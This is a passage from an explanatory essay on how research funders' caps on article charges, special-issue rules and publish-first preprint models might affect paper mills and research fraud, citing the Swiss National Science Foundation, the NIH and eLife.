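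Funders have more power over the fee because they often pay it. The Gates Foundation stopped paying article charges in 2025. From 1 January 2027 the Swiss National Science Foundation will pay nothing towards an article if the journal charges more than 3,500 francs, according to EPFL's *New rules for SNSF Open Access funding* (2026). The Swiss foundation already refuses to pay for papers in special issues. The special-issue rule is more promising against misconduct because it takes money away from the route that paper mills used at Hindawi, whereas the price limit mainly affects expensive journals.

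The United States has been slower. In July 2025 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Jay Bhattacharya, announced a cap on publication costs for the 2026 financial year, after complaining of charges as high as $13,000 a paper. R&D World reports that the agency has not finalised the cap. Shaw wrote in August 2026 that researchers could still pay charges from federal grants, though a proposed rule would forbid it. A stopgap spending bill that the House passed in September blocks what is apparently the same rule until 11 December (Academy for Radiology & Biomedical Imaging Research, *Academy Update*, 2026).

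The new federal access requirement may be pushing more authors into paying to publish. Some publishers allow immediate free access to a paper only if the author buys the gold option, and Shaw says that journals which allow an immediate free copy without a fee are fairly uncommon. Ryus and Melnick (2026), in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, worry about researchers who can't afford this. The concern for misconduct is that the requirement has enlarged the market for author charges.

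A cap might make journals less careful. FABBS (2025), a federation of American behavioural-science societies, warned the NIH that publishers could accept more papers to make up for lower charges. A journal that had to cut its fee from $6,000 to $3,000 would need twice as many papers to earn the same income. FABBS also feared that cheaper journals would raise their prices to the cap. Neither effect is certain, and no one has yet measured what a cap does to fraud. A cap also wouldn't affect many of the mills' customers, such as Chinese hospital doctors, whose fees don't come from American or Swiss grants.

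A more radical plan is to publish first and review afterwards. *Publishing Without Journals* proposes an open archive where papers appear without waiting for an editor and reviewers sign their reviews. The journal *eLife* has moved partway towards this since 2023. It publishes reviews beside the papers it chooses to review and no longer accepts or rejects those papers. On 3 December 2026, according to Newsroom America (2026), the NIH said it would soon propose that all the researchers it supports share their results as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

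Publishing papers before review would take away the two things an author-pays journal sells to a cheat, a quick decision and the status of an accepted paper. Signed reviews could also bring more credit to people who expose fakes, but they could expose those people to lawsuits like the one against Data Colada. An archive can't make anybody review a dull paper, so most fakes might go unread. No evidence yet shows whether publishing first changes how often people fabricate, and much will depend on whether employers start to count preprints. If they do, anyone could post an invented study for free and list it on a CV the same day.
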